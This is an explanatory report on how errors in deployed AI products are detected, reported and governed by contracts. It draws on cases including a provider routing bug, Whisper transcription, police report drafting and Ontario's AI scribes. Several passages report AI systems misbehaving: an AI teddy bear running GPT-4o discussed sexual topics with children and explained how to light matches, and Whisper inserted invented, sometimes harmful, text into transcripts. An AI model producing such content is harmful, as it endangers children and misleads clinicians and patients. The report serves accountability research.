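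Anthropic's usual tests were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and gradual release to small groups first. A benchmark would struggle to detect a fault of this size. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points either way. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and the model gets all of those wrong, the score falls by 0.64 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by nearly 13 points, but only if the test ran during those hours and through the same routing as customers' requests. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, partly to catch such routing errors.

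The privacy controls that limited engineers' access to conversations were strictest where nobody had submitted feedback, so they probably hid API traffic most. Users of Claude's apps or Claude Code can submit feedback with one click or a short command, but an accounting program that calls the API has neither option. The examples engineers could study therefore came mostly from people who read their answers and reported problems.

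How much a business suffered from the routing bug depended heavily on where it bought the model.

| Where the customer bought Sonnet 4 | Highest share of requests misrouted | Misrouted out of 2,000 letters at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic directly | 16%, in one hour | 320 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% | 3 or 4 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | fewer than 0.01 |

At the initial rate of 0.8%, a broker buying directly would have had about 16 of its 2,000 letters misrouted in August, though a misrouted letter isn't necessarily wrong.

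Customers also found out late. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a 9 September notice that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. The notice came 35 days after the bug began, so a provider's 30-day log would have lost the first few days. The post-mortem gave the percentages on 17 September, when Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved. As far as these two documents show, a firm could learn that its requests had been at risk during those weeks, but not which ones the wrong servers had answered.

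### Later investigations

Around the release of a new model on 15 September 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increasingly complained that it was getting worse. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, said that neither the company's own use of the tool nor its main product metrics had shown a problem, but OpenAI investigated anyway.

The team improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and they were soon working through more than 100 issues a day. They also built statistical models of hourly user retention, meaning how many people kept using the product, and looked for links with hardware type, software version and time of day. Tests and the retention data both indicated slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. Engineers also found a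 bug in constrained sampling, Codex's equivalent of a structured-output mode, that had made some answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. But Tibo reported no single large fault that would explain the complaints, so some of what users noticed may not have been a decline.

Retention reflects dissatisfaction that people never report, but it is nearly useless for monitoring a pipeline. A programmer who gets bad code may stop work early or try a competitor, but the broker's software will send the same 2,000 letters next month however badly the model reads them.

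In its account of the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic describes the three product changes behind them:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
2. On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
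3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The second change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and many staff weren't using the public version of the program. Anthropic says it was able to find the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

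Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, InfoQ (2026) reports. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic hasn't confirmed all of her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match its own account. A business that logs its own traffic could do the same kind of analysis without waiting for its provider, and would have the advantage over the provider of seeing whole sessions.

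These three faults did not affect API customers, but a company that builds its own product on the API makes the same kinds of changes, such as adding a line to a prompt or clearing old text to save money. It has to find the resulting faults itself, usually with fewer engineers than Anthropic and without thousands of programmers posting about them.

API customers get some warnings. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a possible issue affecting the ordinary API routes and the batch service for large jobs. The first notice did not give a start time or the share of requests affected, so a firm whose overnight job had just finished could not have told from it whether to rerun the job.

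### One model, several hosts

Companies that offer the same open-weight model don't always run it the same way. Many save money by quantising it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Others add a hidden watermark to the text or get a technical setting wrong. A customer who sees only the model's name has little reason to suspect any of this.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to check from outside. They collect answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy of the model, then compare how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

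D = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured as the number of positions where both have the same character. If the host is running the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as much as the reference answers resemble each other, and D will be close to zero. Comparing one set of reference answers with another shows how large D gets by chance.

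They applied this to 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. For each prompt set they used 20 to 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team shared nothing with the company before publication.

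Different output isn't necessarily worse. On coding tasks, the size of the difference in output was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are two years old, and the companies have probably changed their systems many times since, so the results are more useful as evidence that hosts can differ than as a guide to choosing one today.

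This test suits business customers mainly because they don't need to know the right answers. The broker could save 250 answers today, send the same letters next month and test whether the model's behaviour has changed. Each of the 2024 audits cost less than a dollar per prompt set. The test would detect a new model version, heavy quantisation or a badly broken setting. It would probably have missed Anthropic's routing bug at its initial rate of 0.8%, or about two answers in 250. It also can't find an error that was there from the start, such as confusing old and new excesses, because the error will appear in both samples.

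Customers can't check a closed model against public weights, but they can compare hosts. Anthropic aims for the same quality on every platform, but in August 2025 two of its three bugs affected only customers who used its own service. A firm that sent the same test letters to Claude through Anthropic and through Bedrock might have noticed the difference, particularly in late August.

The problem is worse when the seller isn't authorised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same kind of test to three shadow APIs, which are services that claim to sell access to official models. One service's answers under the names GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed measurably from OpenAI's own on competition maths problems and graduate-level science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test wouldn't prove a service honest, since it covers only the prompts they tried. If a customer of such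 a service reports a wrong answer to OpenAI, engineers may look for a fault in a model that never received the question.

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check the companies that host them, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In 2025, Moonshot began publishing comparisons between its own service for its Kimi models and outside hosts. It sends the same requests to each and checks whether the hosts' copies make tool calls when the original does and whether the calls follow the required format. This gives Moonshot some information about copies whose traffic it never receives. But a tool call in the right format can still contain a wrong value, and comparing hosts with the original won't reveal a mistake that the original also makes.

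## How failures in embedded products came to light

Monitoring by providers and customers rarely catches a wrong answer inside a product that another company has built, but some of these failures have become public. In the five cases below, the people who found the problem were mostly academics, campaigners, journalists and auditors. Ordinary readers had a good chance of spotting it in only one case.

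### Medical notes that rely on Whisper

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, turns recorded speech into text. Anyone can download it, and many companies have built it into their own products. The company Nabla adapted it to medical language for a tool that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool and it had handled about 7 million visits.

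Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. When one speaker in a research recording talked about picking up bread and peanut butter, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In another transcript it made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing speech. The team used 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change between runs, while correctly transcribed words stay the same, so the team hand-checked clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. Whisper had invented text for 187 clips,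 or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a false medical condition. The true number of clips with invented text is probably higher, because the method misses those for which Whisper invented the same sentence twice.

Even if only about 1% of clips contain invented text, a longer recording is likely to contain some. A 15-minute visit contains 90 ten-second clips, and if invented text occurs at random in 1% of them, the chance of at least one instance is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. For a half-hour meeting it is 84%. This may explain why the engineers and researchers the AP interviewed gave much higher figures. One who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000.

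The 60% figure is not an estimate for Nabla's notes. Nabla's version had extra training, the interviews included many people who pause a lot, which makes invented text more likely, and an invented sentence in the transcript may not reach the summary. The clinician, who was in the room, also reads the note and must edit and approve it, which is a better check than most model outputs get.

However, nobody can check afterwards how well those clinicians did, because Nabla erases the audio, for what it calls data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Patients' visits are confidential too, so outsiders can't collect examples. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, pointed out that deaf people reading captions also can't identify the invented parts.

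The AP's story appeared 25 months after Whisper's release and eight months after the study. The story and the study are not fully independent, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both. The engineers' accounts, however, are separate evidence.

Whisper had improved by then. In the two spring runs, 312 of the 374 transcripts of the 187 clips contained invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced any, a drop too large to be explained by chance. They attribute it to updates from late November.

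The problem hasn't gone away, though. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested a large version of Whisper on recordings without speech, and it wrote text for 87% of them. Adjusting the model's internal activity cut this to 27%. Other developers have trained models on Whisper's transcripts, which can spread the defect to those models, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

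### Police reports written with Draft One

Axon sells police forces a program called Draft One. It gives the audio from an officer's body-worn camera to a version of ChatGPT, which drafts the police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the force's records system. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that the company doesn't store the model's original draft "by design", to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. The logs record that an officer asked for a draft and signed the statement, but not what the model wrote or what the officer changed.

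Some forces couldn't list the reports that officers had written this way. The Lafayette police in Indiana told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure sentence in each report and could search for its wording. Axon keeps track of such reports itself. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for them in August 2024, the force struggled to find them until Axon exported a list from its own data.

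EFF's main finding is that if a police report contains an error, nobody can tell whether the officer or the model made it. EFF didn't show that any particular report was wrong. The closest it came to documenting a failure was finding a bug that let officers, on at least three occasions, bypass the safeguards meant to make them read a draft before submitting it.

In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended deleting the drafts by saying that police have always kept only the final report, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every one. This is a fair point about accountability for a single case. A defence lawyer can also compare the report with the camera recording, which the patient of a doctor using Nabla can't do. But a force would need the deleted drafts to measure how often the model errs and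 how often officers catch the errors, and a software company's engineers would need them to fix the fault.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, does not accept police narratives written with AI. At the time of the investigation, California's legislature was considering a bill, SB 524, that would require police forces to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

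### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its annual toy safety survey, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group had bought four toys with built-in chatbots and talked to them. One of them, a bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma explained how to light a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, discussed sexual topics in detail (The National, 2025). It also introduced sexual ideas that the testers hadn't raised.

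Crowd scrutiny works especially poorly for a toy like this. Its makers market it for children, who may not know that an answer is inappropriate, and a parent in the next room doesn't hear it. The conversation doesn't appear on a screen either, so nobody can photograph it.

OpenAI said within days that it had suspended FoloToy. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, the company says that its rules on minors apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". Abuse monitoring is meant to find sexual conversations with children, though not errors such as a misread invoice. OpenAI may have had earlier warnings that it didn't publish, but as far as its public statements show, it acted because a consumer group had bought the bear and warned about it.

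FoloToy stopped selling its toys, carried out a safety audit and resumed sales the same month. Futurism found that FoloToy's customers could again choose an OpenAI model for the bear, this time GPT-5.1, so OpenAI's suspension of the company had lasted two weeks at most.

### Apple's news summaries

Of the cases here, only the one involving Apple's notification summaries was visible to the public. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, condenses several notifications from the same app into a line or two. In December 2024, in the week the feature launched in the UK, its summary of BBC News notifications included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of a US health-insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and reported the complaint on its own site.

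The mistake was very easy to notice. Many people follow the news, the false claim concerned a famous case, and, as 9to5Mac explained, users could tap the summary to read the original notifications. They could also share a screenshot without exposing private information. The BBC had a strong reason to act because readers would blame it for the false headline.

Even so, Apple took about a month to act. A journalist had already found that the feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested", Willison notes. Apple declined to comment on the BBC's first report. It suspended the summaries in January 2025, after further false alerts named the winner of a darts final before the match and announced that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*.

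Apple suspended the summaries only for news and entertainment apps. The feature also summarised notifications from other apps, such as personal messages, where only the recipient is in a position to spot a mistake. As Willison understands it, a small model on the phone writes the summaries. If so, Apple would have no copy of the wrong ones unless somebody sent it a screenshot.

### Ontario's audit of AI scribes

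An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and writes the doctor's note. Since April 2025, health workers in Ontario have been able to buy one from 20 vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency chose the vendors.

Supply Ontario had given every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the notes. All 20 approved systems made mistakes:

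- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses", that was not in the recordings.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six did so in both.

These figures imply a high error rate on the test. If both recordings mentioned a drug and every system was equally likely to get each one wrong, 12 failures out of 20 would mean an error in about 37% of notes. If only one recording mentioned a drug, 60% of the notes for that recording would contain an error. But two recordings can't represent a province's consultations, and the evaluators may have chosen difficult ones. The test could also have made the systems look better than they were, since the vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times and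 submitted the best result.

The evaluators therefore saw the errors before any approved system went on sale. The errors hardly affected the result because accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. A vendor needed 371 points, which it could reach even with a zero for accuracy.

OntarioMD, a body that helps doctors adopt digital tools, had told doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had done so. The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, responded that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had come up in testing, CP24 (2026) reports. Doctors probably catch many wrong drug names, since they know what they prescribed. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

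Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and to look into making confirmation mandatory, but it rejected the advice to give accuracy and security more weight. The auditor will check on progress after two years and again after five, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank.

### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Who read the output | What record remained | Who found the problem | How long it took | What changed |
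| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper in medical notes | Clinicians | The notes; Nabla erased the audio | Academics and engineers, then journalists | 25 months from Whisper's release to the AP story | Fewer inventions after late 2023 |
| Draft One | Police officers | The final report and the recording, but no AI draft | A digital-rights group, which found that nobody could trace errors | At least 11 months from the first known records request | A proposed law on keeping drafts |
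| Kumma | Children | The testers' own conversations | A consumer group | Days from publication to suspension; time on sale before that unclear | A safety audit and a newer model |
| Apple's summaries | The public | The original notifications and screenshots | Journalists and the BBC | About a month from complaint to suspension | Apple suspended news summaries |
| Ontario's scribes | Clinicians | The test recordings and the evaluators' comments | The buyer's evaluators; the auditor made it public | 13 months from approval to publication | Minimum scores in future purchases |

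Everyone who documented a wrong output had both the output and something to compare it with. Koenecke and colleagues had human transcripts, Supply Ontario had written the scenario, and the BBC had its own headline. Nabla and Axon don't keep both, since Nabla erases the recording after keeping the text, and Axon discards the text but leaves the police force with the recording.

The cases also suggest that companies respond quickly to publicity, at least when the failure is embarrassing and easy to understand. OpenAI acted within days in the case of the bear. This partly supports the argument for wide release, but a tester who sets out to provoke a failure could also do so with a prototype.

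The table can't show that outsiders find most failures, because it includes only cases that became public. If a hospital discovered a faulty AI scribe, cancelled the contract and told nobody, the case would be missing. Draft One is included only because a campaign group went looking for records, although none of its reports is known to be wrong.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers who want more than a few cases turn to incident databases, whose entries come mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Whisper archives an article about Koenecke's study. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. An AI system wrote the summary in its entry on Ontario, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026).

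These entries are good evidence that a kind of failure exists, but poor evidence of how common it is or when it happened. The Ontario entry is dated to the audit, over a year after the evaluators saw the errors, and it covers the products of 20 companies. The Whisper entry describes laboratory tests. Any wrong notes from the 7 million visits have no entries of their own, because no reporter could see them.

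The number of entries for any kind of use is roughly:

E = W × q

The number of published failures depends on how many wrong outputs there are and on the chance that each one becomes a published story. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public chat produces 1,000 wrong outputs in some period and 1 in 100 becomes a story, while automated pipelines produce 100,000 and 1 in 100,000 does. A database of these stories would contain ten chat failures and one pipeline failure, although pipelines had produced 100 times as many errors. Anyone who used the entries to estimate the ratio of chat errors to pipeline errors would be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

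Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, q rises and so does E, even if the models are no worse. A fall in E could mean that models improved, that editors lost interest, or that use moved from chat windows into other software.

Journalists favour failures with an identifiable victim, a well-known company or a quotable output, and the teddy bear case had all three. Even if a claim exposes the broker's wrong flood excess, which has none of these, the error looks like an insurance dispute.

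Social media posts avoid some of these filters because they need no editor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drew on them for its 2026 study of AI misbehaviour. Posts can reveal small failures on the day they happen, including ones no journalist would cover. But they depend on many people scrutinising a system's output, so they cover chatbots and coding agents best and leave out most of what happens in clinics, police stations and accounts departments. People also share what is strange or alarming, so an agent that defies an instruction is more likely to be posted about than a wrong number in a database. Some posts will be exaggerated or faked, and a researcher who sees only a screenshot can't always tell.

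Both sources also lack the total number of outputs, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate. Koenecke and colleagues could report a rate of 1.4% because they chose the 13,140 clips themselves. Combining databases would add cases and remove duplicates, but would not reveal failures missing from all of them.

### How outsiders can test and report

Security researchers have an established way to report flaws in ordinary software. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publish. Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Published flaws get standard identifiers, so anyone who runs the software can look up whether a flaw affects them.

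*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed something similar for general-purpose AI. It recommended that testers use a standard form to report flaws, and that providers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes and protect good-faith testers. It also recommended a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects, because the same flaw may occur in several companies' models. For example, a report about Whisper sent only to OpenAI wouldn't reach the developers who trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, or a company like Nabla that had adapted its own copy.

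Testers need legal protection because testing can look like misuse. A researcher who poses as a child and tries to get a chatbot to discuss sex is doing what an abuse monitor is meant to stop, and the provider may close the account. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and researchers may also worry about laws against unauthorised access to computers. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers asked providers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

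One objection is that someone with bad intentions can claim to be a tester, and a provider can't easily tell the difference from the traffic alone. Another is that broad programmes would attract many trivial or wrong reports, which somebody has to read. Requiring a reproducible example would filter out many of these, but testers would struggle to provide one for faults that appear only some of the time, such as Whisper's invented text.

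A provider's promise also does little to help a tester examine someone else's product. The bear was unusual because anyone could buy one. Axon sells Draft One to police forces and vendors sell scribes to clinics, so a tester first has to find a customer willing to help, and the customer's contract with the vendor may not allow it. EFF got round this by requesting public records, but private companies have no duty to answer such requests, and an outsider may not know that, for example, an insurer's letters go through a model.

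Even a tester who can use the product may not be able to tell which part caused a failure. The customer or vendor chooses the instructions, adds documents and sometimes retrains the model, so when a tester reports a bad answer to the model's provider, the provider may correctly reply that the fault lies in the product. FoloToy let its customers choose which model would power the bear, so two families with the same toy could have had different failures.

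The usual alternative is to test the underlying model separately. Koenecke and colleagues could do this because Whisper was publicly available and a research archive let them use its recordings. Such a study gives a hospital good reason to test a scribe built on Whisper, but the hospital still has to do so itself, because the product may be better or worse than the model inside it.

A large buyer is often better placed to test these products than outsiders are. Supply Ontario could make every bidder process the same recordings, without needing a safe harbour or access to real patients' data. If it repeated the test each year with a few dozen new recordings and live demonstrations, it could track error rates, which incident databases don't provide. It could also publish the results by vendor. The auditor reported that 12 systems recorded the wrong drug but didn't name them, so a doctor choosing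 from the list can't use the report to avoid them.

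## What contracts require customers and providers to report

A hospital that finds the wrong drug in an AI scribe's note can usually choose whether to tell the company behind the model. A contract could require customers to report serious errors, but the large providers' standard business terms don't. They mostly require customers to report security problems, such as a stolen password, and let customers decide whether to report wrong answers.

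### What customers must report

OpenAI's services agreement covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement. Customers must "promptly notify OpenAI" if they learn of unauthorised access to their account or to the service. They have no matching duty to report wrong outputs, and they are "solely responsible" for evaluating whether an output is accurate enough for their purpose. The clauses on notification and evaluation have the same wording in OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 and in a copy approved in April 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government.

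Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly require a customer to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes its account has been compromised or is under attack. Feedback about the service is at the customer's "sole discretion", and Anthropic may use it without owing the customer a reply or anything else in return. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* shows that these terms, dated 17 June 2025, were still current on 21 October 2026.

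The other three companies follow the same pattern. A 2025 copy of Google's cloud agreement requires prompt notice of unauthorised use or access. Microsoft's 2025 terms required customers to report possible misuse of their accounts and any security incident. Its code of conduct for AI services also required customers to give users a way to report problems, but those reports went to the customer rather than to Microsoft. Amazon made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and left them to evaluate whether AI outputs were accurate.

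OpenAI now requires customers to report errors in purchases made by agents, but to the bank or payment provider rather than to OpenAI. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require the customer to monitor its accounts and raise any errors promptly. If an agent pays a supplier €14,800 instead of €1,480, the customer must therefore tell its bank, which may recover the money but can't correct the model.

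### What providers must tell customers

Providers mainly have to give notice of changes they plan. OpenAI must email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which requires 30 days' written notice. The rule doesn't cover features still in testing. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Google promises reasonable notice before it discontinues a generally available service or makes it materially worse.

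A company can't give advance notice of a fault it hasn't discovered, but a contract could set a deadline for telling customers afterwards. Anthropic's commercial terms set no such deadline, so its public notice about misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, 35 days after the bug began, was not late under the contract. OpenAI's duty to email customers might cover a faulty update, but the customer would have to argue that the update reduced the service's "functionality". That is hard to argue if the service still answers every request and only a few more answers are wrong.

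For personal data, however, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* requires the company to notify customers of breaches. If a thief copied the broker's letters from OpenAI's servers, the broker would be entitled to know, but it has no similar right to know that the model has been misreading those letters.

| Provider and date of terms | Must the customer report wrong outputs? | What must the customer report? | When must the provider give notice? | Who checks accuracy? |
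| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | No | Unauthorised access | Updates that materially reduce functionality; personal data breaches | Customer |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | No; feedback is voluntary | A compromised or attacked account | Changes to certain policies and terms; no deadline for model faults | Customer, which must also warn its users |
| Google Cloud, 2025 copy | No | Unauthorised use or access | Discontinued services and material adverse changes | Customer |
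| Microsoft, 2025 | No | Account misuse and security incidents | Retirement of a model | Customer |
| Amazon, 2025 | No | No general duty to report errors | Discontinued services or major features | Customer |

These are standard terms, and a bank spending millions can negotiate its own. The five customers that supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue may well have agreed with Anthropic on how to report errors and how quickly it must respond. A small broker will almost certainly accept the standard terms.

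### Why staying quiet is easier

Under the sales law of nearly every US state, a buyer who accepts faulty goods must tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose any remedy, which gives buyers a good reason to report defects. AI providers' terms mostly remove the remedy, and with it this reason to report. OpenAI supplies its service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that "defects will be corrected". It does promise that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, so a customer could complain if a documented feature didn't work. Anthropic's closest equivalent is a promise that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in line with its model cards, the documents describing each model. A wrong output, such as an incorrect flood excess, would rarely breach either promise.

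Even a customer with a valid claim might recover little. Both companies limit their liability for most claims to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the broker pays 2p per letter for 2,000 letters a month, its annual bill is £480, about a fifth of the £2,250 lost on a single wrong excess. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

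Under these terms, the customer also carries much of the risk of publicly admitting an error. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over the customer's application. A software vendor that openly blamed the model for a wrong output could attract a lawsuit and then have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. Disputes between OpenAI or Anthropic and their commercial customers go to arbitration, which is usually private, so they don't normally leave the public record a court case would.

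Customers own their outputs under both companies' terms, and Anthropic treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information. A customer may therefore publish a wrong answer if its duties to its own clients allow it. Under the confidentiality clause, Anthropic can't show one customer an error it sees in another's traffic. It could still describe the fault in general terms, as it did with its infrastructure bugs.

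Publicity clauses matter more because a useful warning usually names the product. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making "any public statement about its relationship" with the other without written permission. A hospital that announced an error in a tool it had built on OpenAI's API would probably have to reveal that it was a customer. It could argue that the warning was about a wrong output, not the relationship, but its lawyers might not want to rely on that argument. Anthropic's agreement lets it name a customer publicly unless the customer opts out, and the customer must consider in good faith any request for a quote about why it uses the service. The clause makes it easier for Anthropic to collect praise, though it doesn't forbid customers from criticizing the service.

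Terms on testing vary in the same way. A customer may test a model on its own old letters, as the broker could. But OpenAI bans attempts to bypass its safety measures, and a customer that does so loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect damages. Testing whether a children's toy can be led into sexual conversation could come close to breaking this rule.

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced, barred customers from using these products commercially or showing their output to a third party unless Google agreed in writing. Early testers are well placed to find mistakes before a wider release, but under these terms they couldn't compare examples in public without Google's permission.

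Amazon's 2025 service terms came closest to requiring customers to share evidence of errors. Customers could benchmark Amazon's services, but a customer that ran or published a benchmark had to give Amazon everything needed to repeat the test, even if the results were kept private. This requirement did not cover wrong outputs that customers came across in ordinary use.

A general duty to report errors could greatly increase the number of reports providers receive, if customers obeyed it. In the earlier invented example, where people read 2% of outputs and one recognised error in 100 leads to a report, the provider receives one report per 25,000 wrong outputs. If a contract raised the share of recognised errors reported to one in two, the provider would receive one report per 500 wrong outputs, the same as in the public-chat example.

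The main objection is that firms might check less, since a firm that doesn't check outputs has nothing to report. If the new duty led them to read 1% of outputs instead of 2%, the provider would receive one report per 1,000 wrong outputs, which is still far better than before. A stronger duty would require a minimum amount of checking, but few customers would accept that cost without a lower price.

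### A wrong drug name in a chain of contracts

Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe from a software vendor, which gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A doctor notices that a note lists the wrong drug and corrects it. For the error to reach Anthropic, it has to pass through several contracts:

1. From the hospital to the vendor. Software contracts usually offer support and leave it to the customer to open a ticket, so the hospital may have no duty to report. A careful buyer could add one.
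2. From the vendor to Amazon. The vendor has no general contractual duty to report a wrong output. It will probably fix its own prompt, as the broker would.
3. From Amazon to Anthropic. Any duty depends on the agreement between the two companies, which the hospital and vendor haven't signed.

The vendor could also write to Anthropic directly. Anthropic has had separate terms for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, so a vendor that buys through Amazon may still have a contract with Anthropic. But under Anthropic's standard terms, the report would be voluntary feedback.

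Contracts more reliably pass on accuracy warnings in the other direction, from model providers to users. Anthropic requires its customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, a page from a database of contract wording, lists three software agreements that repeat this warning almost word for word and bind the vendor's customers to Anthropic's terms. IPsoft, another software vendor, passes on terms from Google and Anthropic and applies its own disclaimers to the AI features.

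In a chain like this, the hospital gets a warning that outputs may be wrong and takes on the job of catching the errors. Its lawyers probably accepted these terms without any doctor reading them. The warning is also too general to help much with a particular fault. A doctor who knows only that the scribe sometimes makes mistakes has to check everything equally, but could look for two similar drug names if told that the scribe confuses them.

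Notice of such a fault could also fail to get from Anthropic to the hospital. Anthropic doesn't normally see traffic on Bedrock, so it may not know that the hospital exists. It can tell Amazon or publish a notice, but whether the hospital hears about the fault depends on the vendor.

The reporting chain would work better for a theft of the patients' records. Data-protection agreements typically require a company that handles personal data to tell its customer about a breach, and that customer to tell its own. Contracts could require the same for a wrong drug name, but they would need to define which errors count, since a vendor can't usefully send Anthropic every misspelling. A stolen database is easier to recognise as a breach.

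### Programmes that buy visibility

Contracts set what customers must report and also limit what a provider may do with business traffic. OpenAI may use customers' content to run the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Searching that content for invoices the model misread could arguably count as improving the services. If so, OpenAI would need permission to look for these errors in text it already holds.

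Some providers offer customers free use in return for that permission. In 2025, OpenAI gave eligible developers who shared their API traffic up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to 10 million on its smaller ones. Google's terms for the unpaid version of the Gemini API allowed the company to use prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers could read some of them.

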